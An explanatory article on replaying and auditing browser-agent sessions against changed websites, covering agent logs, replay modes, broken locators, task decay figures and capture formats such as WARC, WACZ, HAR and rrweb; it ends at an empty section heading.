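# Replaying browser agent sessions against web pages that have since changed

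## What does it mean to replay a browser agent's session?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating web pages. It reads a page, clicks or types, and then reads the next page. People use these agents to search for products, compare offers, send messages and make purchases. Each run leaves a session log, which records in order what the agent observed, what it did, and at which address. Replaying a session means recreating it from this log, usually to check it. This is hard because the pages came from somebody else's server, and a week later the same address may return different prices, a different layout or nothing at all.

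Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest walking boots in size 42 from a web shop. The agent searches for walking boots, filters by size, sorts by price, adds a pair at €79 to the basket and pays. A week later the user disputes the purchase, believing that the shop had a cheaper pair in that size. By then the shop lists the same boots at €95 and has moved the filter menu, so nobody can check the claim by opening the current website.

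### How a page reaches the screen

The agent's browser fetched the results page from the shop's server, which did not store it as a single file. When a browser opens an address, it sends the server a request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers share. MDN's *How the web works*, a beginners' guide for web developers, shows a short GET request, the usual kind for fetching something, with a path and a host name. The server's response starts with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a page it cannot find. Headers follow, including the date, and then the body, which here is the page's HTML, text with markup that describes the content.

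MDN's *Populating the page* describes the remaining steps. The browser turns the HTML into the DOM, a tree of page elements, and requests stylesheets, scripts and images as it finds references to them. It combines the DOM with the style rules, works out the size and position of every visible element, and paints the result. It also builds an accessibility tree, which lists elements by their role and label (a button, "Search"). Screen readers use this tree, and agents often do too.

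Scripts can change the DOM after the HTML has arrived, and they can send requests at any time without reloading the page. The tutorial site javascript.info gives loading a user's information and submitting an order as examples. Suppose the boot shop's HTML contains an empty list, and a script then requests the products and prices and fills the list in. The €79 would never have been in the HTML, and a person who saved only that file would have a page without boots. When the agent chose size 42, a script may have fetched a new list while the address stayed the same. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) explains that such later changes are not part of the first response and that it takes a browser to produce them.

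Cookies also affect what the server returns. HTTP is stateless by default, so the protocol alone does not identify two requests as coming from the same visitor. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* explains that the server therefore sends a small piece of data, often a session number, which the browser returns with later requests. Shops use cookies to keep users signed in and to keep items in their baskets. The same address can therefore return a personalized page to one visitor and a generic page, or a refusal, to another. If someone opened the boot shop's basket page without the agent's cookie, the basket would presumably be empty.

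The page the agent saw depended on many responses, a set of cookies, and scripts running in one browser at one moment. A logged URL does not restore any of these by itself.

### The agent's loop and its log

The model behind a browser agent controls the browser through the developer's own program. As Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes it, the model returns calls such as "navigate", "read_page" or "left_click", and the program carries them out in a browser and sends back the results. The model then makes further calls until it has an answer for the user. When it reads a page, it receives the accessibility tree as text, with a reference such as ref_2 beside each element. It can click using either a reference or a pair of pixel coordinates. Google's *Computer use* describes much the same cycle, but the model receives a screenshot of the page. Gemini 3.x models also state a reason for each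 action, which the developer's program can log.

Log formats vary a good deal between agents. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, reduce them to one pattern in which step *i* is

*s*ᵢ = (*o*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ),

where *o* is the observation, *r* the agent's reasoning, *a* the action and *u* the address at which the action took place. The step that put the boots in the basket might look like this:

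| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | Product page: "Walking boots", "€79", "Size 42", button "Add to basket" (ref_14) |
| Reasoning | This is the first result after sorting by price, and size 42 is available. Add it to the basket. |
| Action | left_click on ref_14 |
| Address | The product page's address |

Real logs mix such steps with many others. Across 96 runs from two benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 12.26 steps and 5.18 pages per task. Two of the researchers then marked the steps that a checker would need to trace the answer, which were about a quarter of the total. Much of the rest consisted of scrolls, homepage loads, abandoned searches and failed attempts.

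An entry also depends on information it doesn't contain. In Anthropic's scheme, ref_14 is valid only until the tab navigates or its DOM changes materially. A week later, the element it referred to can be identified only if the log has kept the page listing in which the number appeared. By default, that listing covers only visible elements, so it omits a product further down the results until the agent scrolls or asks for more. The tool that lists network requests is off by default, and it returns addresses and status codes but not the contents of the responses.

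The browser may have received a listing for a cheaper pair of boots that never reached the model. If the log holds only what the model received, a checker may be unable to tell whether the shop had no cheaper pair or the agent failed to scroll down to one. To find out, the checker needs a capture, which is a stored copy of what the browser received or displayed during the session.

Some newer agents do not leave a list of clicks. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate interfaces by writing code, and a single call can then combine several actions with loops and conditions. Browser Use, a company with a widely used open-source agent library, made a similar change in version 1.0. The agent now writes Python to control the browser, according to Browser Use's *browser-use 1.0.8*. For earlier versions, Browser Use's *Output Format* lists visited addresses, screenshots, actions with their parameters,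 the model's thoughts, and errors. The new version of that documentation page, Browser Use's *output format*, states that per-step actions no longer exist, although the run's messages remain available. It also warns that the success flag is the agent's own claim. For the boots, one log entry might be a script that filters, sorts and opens the first result. The script could take a different branch if it is run again on a changed page.

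### Four activities called replay

People use the word "replay" for at least four activities, which differ in what runs and on which pages.

| What runs | On which pages | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; a person or program views the stored record | None | What did the agent see? |
| The logged actions | The live site | Would the same actions give the same result now? |
| The logged actions | Captured pages | What did the actions do at the time? |
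| The agent, which decides again | Captured pages | Would it act the same way again? |

Many products let operators view the record of a session. BrowserOS's *audit and replay* describes a timeline of tool calls with their arguments, results and, for most steps, screenshots. In AWS's *browser session recording*, the service uploads a recording of the session to the operator's storage, and the operator can play it back from a console. Nothing runs again, so a viewer of the boots session would still see €79 even though the shop has since raised its price, provided that the record includes that moment.

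The viewer still has to check the right part of the record, because the final screenshot may not reveal a mistake. *VeriCUA* (2026), which presents an automated checker for computer-use agents, includes a shopping run whose final screen shows cheap shoes. The accessibility tree, however, identifies the page as a keyword search rather than the category page and lists prices above the limit. Someone judging the run by the final screenshot alone would probably have passed it. In another recorded case, a phone agent named a park, but a map from 18 steps before the end showed a closer one.

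Re-running the logged actions on the live site tests whether the recorded path still works. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalized web agents, does this before every round of evaluation. If a recorded path fails, a language model checks whether the task is still possible by another route, and the benchmark drops tasks that fail both checks. Researchers also re-run actions to return to a particular point in a session. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) re-ran recorded actions in a fresh browser session up to a chosen step and then intervened. It first had to renumber the page elements, because timestamps and loading order made the DOM differ between sessions.

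A live re-run can help a user who checks soon after the agent finishes. Zhang and colleagues built a viewer that opens the live pages and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolls and filter choices to bring the user to where the agent was. In a study with 14 participants, people who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with this viewer, and 168 seconds with only the agent's answer, source links and step-by-step log. Without the viewer, many of them repeated the agent's steps by hand, including one who redid its sorting and filtering step by step.

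For the week-old purchase, the same viewer would show the boots at €95. If replaying the session on the live site gave a different result, the agent could have made a mistake, or the shop could simply have changed since. *TimeWarp* (2026) similarly argues that content updates that testers can't control limit how reproducible benchmark results from the live web are. The last logged action was also a payment, so replaying it on the live site could charge the buyer again.

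Some systems combine re-running stored actions with new decisions by the agent. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes AgentRR, which checks each stored action before executing it and hands the task back to the agent when the check fails. This is sensible for finishing a task but less useful for checking what happened in the original session, because everything after the first failed check belongs to a new session.

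The third activity repeats the logged actions against a capture of the shop, so later changes to the live shop don't affect the comparison. The browser loads each response from the capture instead of the network, typically from a WARC or HAR archive file. If the capture is complete enough, the click on ref_14 can then open the product page at €79. A checker can also examine content the model didn't observe, for instance by searching the captured product list for a cheaper pair in size 42. Hantke and colleagues call this kind of re-execution an approximation of how the site behaved, because scripts may depend on the current time or random values, and browsers change.

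In the fourth activity, the agent receives the task and the captured pages and chooses its actions afresh. Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, works in roughly this way. According to *WebForge* (2026), models predict the next action, step by step, on cached snapshots. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) makes something similar possible when debugging systems of several cooperating agents. It records every model reply and tool result that the system exposes, so that a later run can start from the recorded values. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so one new decision is weak evidence about the original one. If the agent picks the €79 boots in most of twenty attempts, the operator learns that it tends to pick them, but the user still does not know whether the original choice was right.

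"The same result" can mean different things in a replay. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes several requirements, including matching the printed observations, matching the database changes, and passing the task's automatic check. The study compared two ways of reconstructing failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. The two methods differed widely under a strict standard for accepting a replay, but the difference mostly disappeared when only the final database state and the task check counted. If an agent ordered boots, a re-run might produce the same order even though the page displayed a new banner. That counts as a match if the dispute is about the order, but not if it is about what the agent read.

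### Who wants the check

The user in the boots case mainly wants to know what was on offer. The stored record may be enough to show that, and if not, captured pages are the next thing to check. The shop only wants to establish that the page displayed €79 and that the agent pressed the button to pay. The operator (the company that runs the agent) has to decide whether to refund the user and whether the agent needs repair. Deciding whether it needs repair requires letting the agent decide again, preferably many times.

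An incident investigator may need all of this, often long after the event. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on a recorder for agent runs, lists four questions that follow an incident: what exactly the agent did, whether the record is trustworthy, whether anyone can inspect or reproduce the run later, and what changed and what it affected. On the third question, it says that "'Run it again' is a new experiment, not a reproduction." To address this, it has each replay mode state in advance what it will re-execute and what it will refuse. Without that statement, an investigator who receives a "successful replay" of the boots purchase cannot tell whether the replay only showed a recording or placed a second order.

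## Why do logged actions fail when they are run again on the live site?

Repeating the boots session on the live shop works only if, at every step, the program finds the same element again and the shop responds as it did before. The new price of €95 changes the response. The moved filter menu makes an element harder to find, and most research on re-running browser actions deals with that problem.

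*WaRR* (Andrica and Candea, 2011) describes an early tool for recording a person's actions on a website and repeating them. They built the recorder into Chrome so that users who hit a bug could send developers the clicks, drags and keystrokes that led to it. Each log entry contains the type of action, a description of the element, and the time since the previous action. A click entry also contains the position in the window, as a backup. The description is an XPath, an expression that picks out elements by their properties or place in the DOM. For example, `//td/div[@id="content"]` picks out a `div` with the id "content" directly inside a table cell.

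Recorded XPaths failed on Gmail even without a redesign, because Gmail generated new element ids every time it loaded, so the XPaths matched nothing. Andrica and Candea's tool tried the recorded expression first, then loosened it step by step, for instance by dropping the id or cutting off the start of the path. A looser expression is more likely to match something, but the match may not be the element the user clicked.

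### Finding the same button again

Suppose the boot shop lists sizes 40, 41 and 42 from top to bottom, and the agent clicked 42. The log could identify that option in several ways, each of which fails in a different way.

| What the log contains | How it breaks |
|---|---|
| Coordinates: 212 pixels across, 540 down | A sale banner pushes the list down, and the same point now falls on 41. |
| Selector: third item in the list with the id "size-filter" | The shop adds size 39, and the third item is now 41. If a developer renames the list, the selector matches nothing. |
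| Visible text: "42" | The shop changes the label to "EU 42", or a link reading "42" appears elsewhere on the page. |
| Reference number: ref_14 | A new session numbers the elements afresh. |

Storing several descriptions of an element helps, because they rarely all stop working at once. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) recorded the element's selector, content and coordinates at each step, and used a matching strategy to find the element during playback. They preferred to judge an agent's progress on a task by the page's address, which often stays the same when the layout changes.

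Web developers have long had this problem with the recorded scripts they use to test their own sites. They call any such description of an element a locator. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (2021) cites an earlier finding that failed locators account for 74% of breakages in web tests. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), summarizing research on the subject in *SkillShift-Bench*, note that scripts break mostly because locators change and developers reorganize pages, and less often because a function has been removed. The shop probably still has a size filter that a person would find in seconds.

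### What differs on a second visit

A page's content changes more often than anything else about it, and these changes may not cause an error. For example, if the logged action is "click the first result" and new prices have since reordered the shop's results, the click works but opens a different product.

Two visitors can also see different pages at the same moment. Many shops run A/B tests, which show some visitors a new design and compare its sales with the old one's. The shop often stores a visitor's group in a cookie, so a re-run in a fresh browser may be assigned to the other group. Pages can vary by location too. Pan and colleagues list differences between network addresses among the unsolved problems of testing on live sites, and advise researchers to keep their setup constant.

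A replay can fail because of timing even when the page's code is identical. If the re-run clicks before a script has fetched the list for size 42, it clicks on the old list. Andrica and Candea could not guarantee that a page's scripts would take as long during replay as they had during recording. When they removed the user's pauses from an editing session on Google Sites and replayed it, the site's code tried to use a variable that it had not yet set. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) names filters, endless scrolling and lazy loading as sources of fragile scripts. A page with lazy loading fetches items only as the visitor nears them. The study often traced failures on news and reference sites to temporary pop-ups or a wrong scroll position.

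Pop-ups may disrupt a re-run more than a redesign does. Using their own copies of three web systems, Chen and colleagues tested agents that reuse procedures learned on an earlier visit. In separate tests, they changed the site's version or theme, altered its layout and element attributes, and added windows that blocked clicks until the agent dealt with them. The blocking windows caused the most problems. Improving a stored selector can't prevent this, because the selector may still be correct while a window covers the button.

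Sometimes the site suspects a bot and blocks the re-run with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that in one set of experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in a live-site benchmark. A blocked re-run doesn't show whether the original session was sound.

The product page may also have disappeared. A 404 error makes this obvious, but shops often redirect visitors from a discontinued product to its category page. The next logged click then happens on a page that lists other boots.

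### Differences between sessions on the same site

*Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* shows how much a site can differ between recording and replay, even without a redesign. The paper re-ran recorded actions to return to a chosen step in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow.

To match element numbers across sessions, the researchers normalized the DOM by removing or standardizing whatever varied. They used Claude Code, a coding agent, to compare pages and propose rules, then checked each rule themselves. The published list has 90 rules, plus some whitespace cleanup. The rules replace session tokens, random ids and phrases such as "5m ago" with fixed placeholders, sort items that arrive in varying order, and delete loading spinners. The researchers then renumbered the elements of both pages in sequence and matched those with the same number.

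Many of the rules are specific to ServiceNow, so an operator would presumably need a new list for the boot shop. Normalization also discards details a checker may need. The ServiceNow rules delete list-table rows and catalogue price notes, and replace dates with placeholders. A checker can find a button without these details, but the product rows and prices are the evidence in the boots dispute. The checker could use the normalized page to locate the element, but would have to read the prices from the original.

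### When the wrong click succeeds

A click on the wrong element can go unnoticed for several steps, whereas an error shows where the re-run stopped. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) describes an example from the homepage of Zoom, the video-call service. In September 2022, one selector matched a link that started a phone call to the company. By January 2023, after a redesign, the same selector matched the "Support" button. A test using it would continue and fail later, and a developer would have to trace by hand where it first went wrong.

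In the boots session, the re-run might sort by price, open the first result, add it to the basket and reach the payment page without an error, even if the first result is now a €69 pair that the shop began selling yesterday. Because no error stopped the re-run, someone comparing the two baskets could wrongly conclude that the agent had missed a cheaper pair.

A re-run action can complete without an error and still return a different result. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) measured how often this happens on live tool servers, which give agents data and functions directly, without web pages. It re-ran 246 recorded agent runs. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave the same result as before. About 67% succeeded but returned something different, and the benchmark could attribute only 0.4% to a changed interface or vanished data. Another 320 calls failed for reasons the benchmark could not establish.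 The figures do not carry over directly to websites, because tool servers have no page layout that can change, but they suggest that checking only for errors would miss most of the changes.

### Selectors that repair themselves

Many testing tools now try to repair broken locators automatically. The review *AI-powered software testing tools* (2024) found this feature in 32 tools, 57% of those it covered. If a developer renames a button's id, such a tool can still find the button by its text, position or place in the DOM.

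Similo, an algorithm that Kluge and Stocco studied, shows how this works. It compares the old element *T* with every candidate *C* on the new page and adds up how similar their properties are:

score(*T*, *C*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · similarity(*T*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ).

Each similarity lies between 0 and 1. The weight *w*ᵢ is 1.5 for properties that tend to stay the same, such as the element's type, name and visible text, and 0.5 for less stable ones, such as its position. The method picks the candidate with the highest score. On a benchmark of more than 10,000 pairs of elements, Kluge and Stocco's own combined version found 98.8% of the elements whose locators had broken, under testing conditions they considered realistic.

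This is very useful for ordinary test maintenance. If a developer has only renamed the size filter, the repaired script can still test whether filtering works. But Similo always returns an element, even when the right one no longer exists. On the redesigned Zoom page, it returned "Sign Up Free" instead of "Join". "Join" had changed from a link to a button element, while "Sign Up Free" was still a link and was similar in shape and position to the old "Join".

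A tester wants a script that works on the current site, but an auditor wants to know what the agent's click did last week. If the tool repairs the script without reporting it, the auditor can't tell that the page changed or that an algorithm chose a new target. If the repaired re-run buys the same boots, that is weak evidence that the original clicks would still work. The tool would need to record the old description, the element it chose instead and the score, and somebody would still have to check whether the two elements did the same thing.

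### Letting the agent find its own way

An agent that chooses its actions anew does not need the old selectors, but a redesign can still affect it. *TimeWarp* measures this effect on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop built for the purpose, each with six interfaces. Most of the interfaces imitate successive periods of web design, recreated with the help of archived pages. Search boxes move, menus appear and disappear, and one version of the shop has pop-up advertisements. Each of the 231 goals is repeated on all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks. Because the content and goals stay the same, the interface is the likely cause if an agent does better on one version than another.

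Success rates varied most for agents that relied on screenshots. When the small model Qwen-3 VL 8B received screenshots with numbered marks on the elements, it completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version of the site. When it received the page's HTML instead, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8%. Redesigns probably change a page's appearance more than its underlying text.

Agents trained on a single version of an interface did worse when it changed. A model trained only on the oldest version scored 23.0% on that version, then 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% on the next four. The same model, trained on five versions, scored 29.7% on the sixth, which it had not seen. All the models in these comparisons are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and today's leading agents may do much better.

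TimeWarp also needed successful runs on every version as training data. It could not reuse actions recorded on one version for the others, but it could reuse written plans. People refined a plan for each goal on a single version, and a stronger agent then followed the plans on all six, succeeding on 757 of 768 training tasks. A plan such as "search for walking boots, filter by size 42, sort by price" would probably survive the boot shop's redesign too, but following it would create a new session rather than repeat the logged one.

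### How quickly recorded tasks stop working

The most quoted figure is that 12% of the tasks in the Mind2Web collection expired within a year. *WebForge* repeats it, for example. It comes from Pan and colleagues, who tried 780 of the tasks on the live sites in 2024 and found that 96 were no longer possible. They had already excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, which go out of date fastest, so 12% is probably too low for Mind2Web as a whole.

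Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found much faster decay. They drew 650 Mind2Web tasks at random, about two years after the collection's release, and judged that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded steps. The extra year explains only part of the difference, because Pan and colleagues' 12% does not include tasks that can still be completed by another route when their recorded steps no longer work. The 47% is more relevant to someone who wants to repeat logged actions.

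| Sample | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 780 Mind2Web tasks without dates or times (Pan and colleagues) | About 1 year | 96 expired (12%) |
| 542 tasks kept from that sample (Pan and colleagues) | 3 months | 7 expired; the recorded steps changed for 11 more |
| 650 random Mind2Web tasks (Xue and colleagues) | About 2 years | 47% invalid or with outdated steps |

The three-month check distinguishes tasks that became impossible from tasks that only needed new steps. If the same share failed every three months, about 5% of tasks would become impossible in a year, and about 13% would either become impossible or need new steps. These are rough projections from 18 cases. The tasks had also just passed a check and involved no logins or irreversible actions, so tasks such as purchases may well become outdated faster.

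Reference answers have a similar problem. Among 100 public tasks on live sites, *WebFovea* (2026) found 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity. Another 16 involved sites that the researchers could not reach from their network. They suggest storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so that later readers can see what the site showed when the answer was recorded.

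*PersonaTrail* checks its requests for decay before every round of evaluation. It usually has several recorded runs for the same kind of request, such as finding different books in one genre. It keeps a request if at least three of those runs still reach their recorded end pages. If a request fails both this test and the language model's check but still makes sense, the maintainers can substitute a new target, such as another book in the same genre. They publish dated versions of the benchmark.

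This works well for a benchmark, which needs tasks that are possible today. It is a weak test for an audit, because a re-run can reach the right end page even if every price along the way has changed. Substituting a new target would also defeat the audit's purpose, since the dispute is about one particular pair of boots.

### Small risks over many steps

Even a low failure rate per step adds up. Suppose each logged action still works with probability 0.97, independently of the others. A session of 12 steps, about the average in the logs described earlier, then survives with probability

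0.97¹² ≈ 0.69.

If each step independently had a 97% chance of replaying correctly, nearly a third of 12-step sessions would fail somewhere. PersonaTrail's sessions that span several websites average about 19 steps, and at the same rate only 56% of sessions that long would replay without a failure. Errors in automatic repair also accumulate. If all 12 steps needed a new locator and each repair succeeded 98.8% of the time, the chance that all 12 repairs were correct would be about 87%.

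Assuming that steps fail independently is convenient but unrealistic, because a redesign can break several at once. With a 3% failure risk at each of 12 steps, 97% of sessions would survive if all the steps always failed together, but only 64% would if no session ever had more than one broken step. The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell whether a step worked, and a click on the wrong boots may look like a success.

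Failures late in a session are particularly hard to fix by retrying. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* describes a tool that returns to an earlier step when a script fails and retries from there. This fixed 90% of the failures that involved only scrolling, but only 41% of those that occurred when submitting or confirming a form. In the boots session, that step is the payment, so retrying could also buy a second pair.

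## How do archive formats store what the browser received?

Some capture formats store network traffic, meaning the requests the browser sent and the responses it received. Others store the page as the browser displayed it, which can differ from what the server sent. Suppose the boot shop's server sent a price of €99 and a discount of €20, and a script subtracted the discount. The €79 that the agent read would appear in a screenshot but not in the traffic, and the screenshot wouldn't show where that price came from.

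### WARC: traffic as dated records

Web archives have stored network traffic for about thirty years. The Internet Archive began in 1996 with the ARC format, which it and several national libraries later extended into WARC. WARC has been an ISO standard since May 2009, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2016), a draft of version 1.1, describes a WARC file as a series of records. Each record has a text header, a blank line and then a block of stored data.

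ISO defines eight types of record, and six of them are useful for an agent's session.

| Record type | What it would contain for the boots session |
|---|---|
| warcinfo | The program that made the capture, its version and its operator |
| request | What the browser sent, including headers and cookies |
| response | What the server returned: status code, headers and body |
| resource | A file without its HTTP response, such as a screenshot |
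| metadata | Notes about another record, such as how long a download took |
| revisit | A note that a response matched one already in the archive |

The remaining types are for splitting very large records across files and for converting old files to newer formats.

Every record needs a type, a unique identifier, a date and the length of its block. Requests and responses also need the address. If the shop's script fetched the search results with a GET request, the pair of records might look like this (the identifiers and the digest are invented):

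```
WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: request
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:0b6f2d14-8a3e-4c57-9d20-6e1f7a45c301>
WARC-Date: 2026-11-27T10:14:22.417Z
WARC-Target-URI: https://shop.example/products?q=walking+boots&size=42&sort=price
WARC-Concurrent-To: <urn:uuid:4e9a7c62-15bd-4f08-a3c9-d27b80e6f512>
Content-Type: application/http;msgtype=request
Content-Length: 103

GET /products?q=walking+boots&size=42&sort=price HTTP/1.1
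Host: shop.example
Cookie: session=7f3a

WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: response
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:4e9a7c62-15bd-4f08-a3c9-d27b80e6f512>
WARC-Date: 2026-11-27T10:14:22.417Z
WARC-Target-URI: https://shop.example/products?q=walking+boots&size=42&sort=price
WARC-Payload-Digest: sha1:Q5ZK7M2XHT4WDV6RLN3JYB5CGPAE2SUF
Content-Type: application/http;msgtype=response
Content-Length: 180

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Date: Fri, 27 Nov 2026 10:14:22 GMT
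Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 72

[{"name":"Walking boots","price":79},{"name":"Hiking boots","price":84}]
```

The WARC-Concurrent-To field links the request to its response. The payload is the body without the HTTP headers, which here is the list of two products. Its digest is a short code computed from the payload's bytes, so identical lists have the same digest, and any change to the list would almost certainly produce a different one.

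Both records have the same date because ISO defines the date as the moment the capture began. It does not show when the list finished arriving, although a metadata record can add the download time. *The WARC Format 1.0*, published by the IIPC, a consortium of libraries and archives, allows dates to be recorded only in whole seconds, whereas version 1.1 allows up to nine decimal places. If the agent set the size filter and the sort order within the same second, a version 1.0 file could give both product lists the same date.

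A checker should also look for the WARC-Truncated field before concluding that the shop had no cheaper pair. Recording programs may stop saving a response that exceeds a size or time limit, so cheaper boots could be in the part that was not saved. ISO requires the programs to use this field to mark any response they know is incomplete.

The request record above also contains the agent's session cookie, and ISO's sample request includes a session cookie too. Anyone who receives the file could read the agent's cookie, and perhaps use it if the session is still open.

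### Storing repeated responses once

An agent that moves between search results and product pages receives many of the same files again. To save space, a recording program can compare the digest of each new payload with those already in the archive. If it finds a match, it writes a revisit record with the new date and a reference to the earlier record, and leaves out the body. It can do the same when the server returns status 304, which means that the file has not changed. Common Crawl, which publishes large crawls of the public web, gives an example of such a record from February 2026 for a German Wikipedia page, with a block about 3 kilobytes long.

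A revisit record is evidence that the shop sent the same boots list again at, say, 10:16, but the list itself may be in a different file. An operator that removes duplicates across all its agents' sessions and later deletes the older sessions could lose the only copy of the list.

### Finding a record by address and time

A WARC file has no index of its own. Without one, a program looking for the boots list would have to read the file from the start. pywb's *Indexing*, part of the manual for an open-source program that replays web archives, describes a separate index called CDXJ. The line for the boots response might be:

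```
example,shop)/products?q=walking+boots&size=42&sort=price 20261127101422
{"offset":"48210","length":"611","status":"200","mime":"application/json",
"filename":"boots.warc.gz"}
```

In a real index, each entry is a single line. It starts with the address, with the parts of the host name reversed so that all of a site's subdomains sort together. The time comes next, followed by the record's position and length in the file. Because the lines are sorted, a program can find one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 steps for a million lines. ISO recommends compressing each record separately so that the program can read the one it needs without unpacking everything before it.

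The time in this index has 14 digits, so it is precise only to the second, even if the WARC record has milliseconds. The search may also find no exact match. If a checker asks for the product list at 10:14:40 and the archive has copies from 10:14:22 and 10:14:45, the nearest copy is the later one, which the agent had not yet received. ISO does not recommend a rule for choosing between copies. For an audit, the latest copy from before the observation is probably the right default.

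Archivists originally designed these indexes for GET requests, in which the address usually identifies what the browser wants. A shop's script may instead send the search terms in the body of a POST request, and then every search has the same address. IIPC's *CDX for non-GET requests* describes how pywb deals with this by adding the method and the body to the address in the index. If the body were `{"q":"walking boots","size":42}`, the indexed address would end like this:

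```
/products?__wb_method=POST&q=walking+boots&size=42
```

A search for size 41 would then have its own entry. Without this step, a checker could easily open the product list for the wrong size.

### WACZ: the archive in one package

WARC files, indexes and notes about a session can get separated when somebody copies them. *Announcing WACZ Format 1.0* (2021), by Webrecorder, which develops open-source web archiving tools, introduced a format that puts them all in one ZIP file. A WACZ file has separate folders for the WARC files, the indexes and a list of pages. Its `datapackage.json` file lists everything in the package with its size and a hash (a digest like the one above).

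A reviewer can open one page without downloading the whole package. The viewing program reads the index, finds the record's position and requests only that part of the file. An operator can therefore keep large captures on an ordinary file server.

Each entry in the page list needs only an address and a time. Because filtering may leave the address unchanged, an operator could write one entry for each step of the agent, using the additional properties and page lists that Webrecorder allows:

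```
{"url": "https://shop.example/boots", "ts": "2026-11-27T10:14:22Z",
"title": "Walking boots", "step": 4}
```

The package can also hold the agent's log in a separate folder, as long as `datapackage.json` lists it. An optional extension adds a signature.

### HAR: traffic as a browser reports it

HAR, short for HTTP Archive, is easier to produce because browsers can export it from their developer tools. It was designed mainly for studying why pages load slowly. W3C, the web's main standards body, abandoned the draft HAR specification and marked it "DO NOT USE", but tools still use the format.

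A HAR file is a JSON document with one entry per request. Each entry contains the request, the response, the start time and the duration, which is the sum of several parts:

time = blocked + dns + connect + send + wait + receive.

These stand for queueing, looking up the server's address, connecting, sending the request, waiting for the response and receiving it. If the boots request started at 10:14:22.417 and took 380 milliseconds, the list had fully arrived by 10:14:22.797. A screenshot from 10:14:22.600 probably still showed the old products. You couldn't work this out from the pair of WARC records above alone.

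HAR preserves content less exactly. Response bodies are optional, and programs that include them first decompress them and normally convert text to a standard encoding. In *Thoughts on Archiving HTTP*, Nottingham (2010) objected that HAR stores the results of analysing an exchange rather than the exchange itself, and expected different tools to produce different files from the same traffic. Playwright, Microsoft's open-source library for controlling browsers, later had a bug of roughly this kind. According to GitLink's copy of Playwright's change history, *Commit Graph*, HAR uses the placeholder "x-unknown" when a response has no content type. Playwright's viewer sent this placeholder to the browser as if it were a real type, and Chromium refused to interpret some stylesheets.

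Exported HAR files may also lack cookies. Adobe's *How to generate a HAR file* notes that since version 130, Chrome has left out cookie and authorization headers by default. This makes the file safer to share, but a checker can't use it to see which session number the agent sent with its basket request.

HAR would usually be enough to look up the price of the boots. WARC is better if somebody may later need the server's original response, or wants to use the many tools libraries have built for the format.

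### Captures of the displayed page

All the formats described so far store the files that make up a page, so a browser has to run the shop's scripts again to display it. Captures of the displayed page avoid this because they store what the scripts produced.

Screenshots are the simplest kind of record. They contain the pixels of the page, usually only the part visible in the browser window, and a video captures the same thing over time. They reliably show that "€79" was on the screen, but not which address a button led to or which products were further down the page.

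MHTML stores a page's HTML, styles and images in a single file, like an e-mail with attachments. When Chrome saves a page as MHTML, it writes out the DOM as it stands at that moment, so the file includes products that a script added. The reviewer sees the boots as the agent's browser had them, but the size filter does not work because Chrome does not run scripts when it reopens the file.

A DOM snapshot is the same idea in a form that an automation tool can save quickly at every step. Its contents vary by tool. The testing tool Vitest, for example, stores the element tree, form values, scroll positions and the styles it can read, but leaves out images and canvas pixels by default. A canvas is an area where a script draws directly, often for maps and charts. BrowserStack's *Canvas elements not captured/bad state* explains that the drawing exists only in the page's memory, so BrowserStack's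 tool saves it separately as an image. Cypress, another testing tool, used to show a placeholder instead and still misses canvases in some components. If the boot shop drew its size chart on a canvas, a snapshot might show an empty rectangle where the agent had seen the chart.

A series of snapshots leaves gaps between steps. The open-source library rrweb fills them by recording a stream of DOM changes. It stores one complete snapshot at the start, then records each later change, such as a new element, altered text, a scroll or a mouse movement, along with its time. The player rebuilds the first snapshot and applies the changes in order, without running the site's scripts. Playback looks like a video, but "€79" is still text that a program can search for. By default, rrweb stores the addresses of images rather than the images themselves, so playback a week later may show a newer picture or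 none. Operators can set it to mask form input, which protects passwords but may hide the size that the agent typed.

| Capture | Keeps | Loses | Can a reviewer click in it? | Must scripts run again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARC or WACZ | Requests and responses with their headers | The page as displayed | Yes, where the capture has the responses | Yes |
| HAR | Requests, timings and often response bodies | Exact bytes, often cookies, the page as displayed | Yes, with software that serves the responses | Yes |
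| Screenshot or video | Pixels | Text, links, anything outside the picture | No | No |
| MHTML | The DOM, styles and images at one moment | Earlier and later states, the work of scripts | Links only, and they lead to the live site | No |
| DOM snapshot | Elements, form values, scroll positions | Often canvases and some images | Can scroll and inspect; the shop's functions don't work | No |
| rrweb stream | The DOM and its changes over time | By default, images and canvases; responses never displayed | Can pause and inspect; the shop's functions don't work | No |

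In the boots dispute, only a traffic capture can show whether the server sent data about a cheaper pair that the page did not display.

### What current agent tools record

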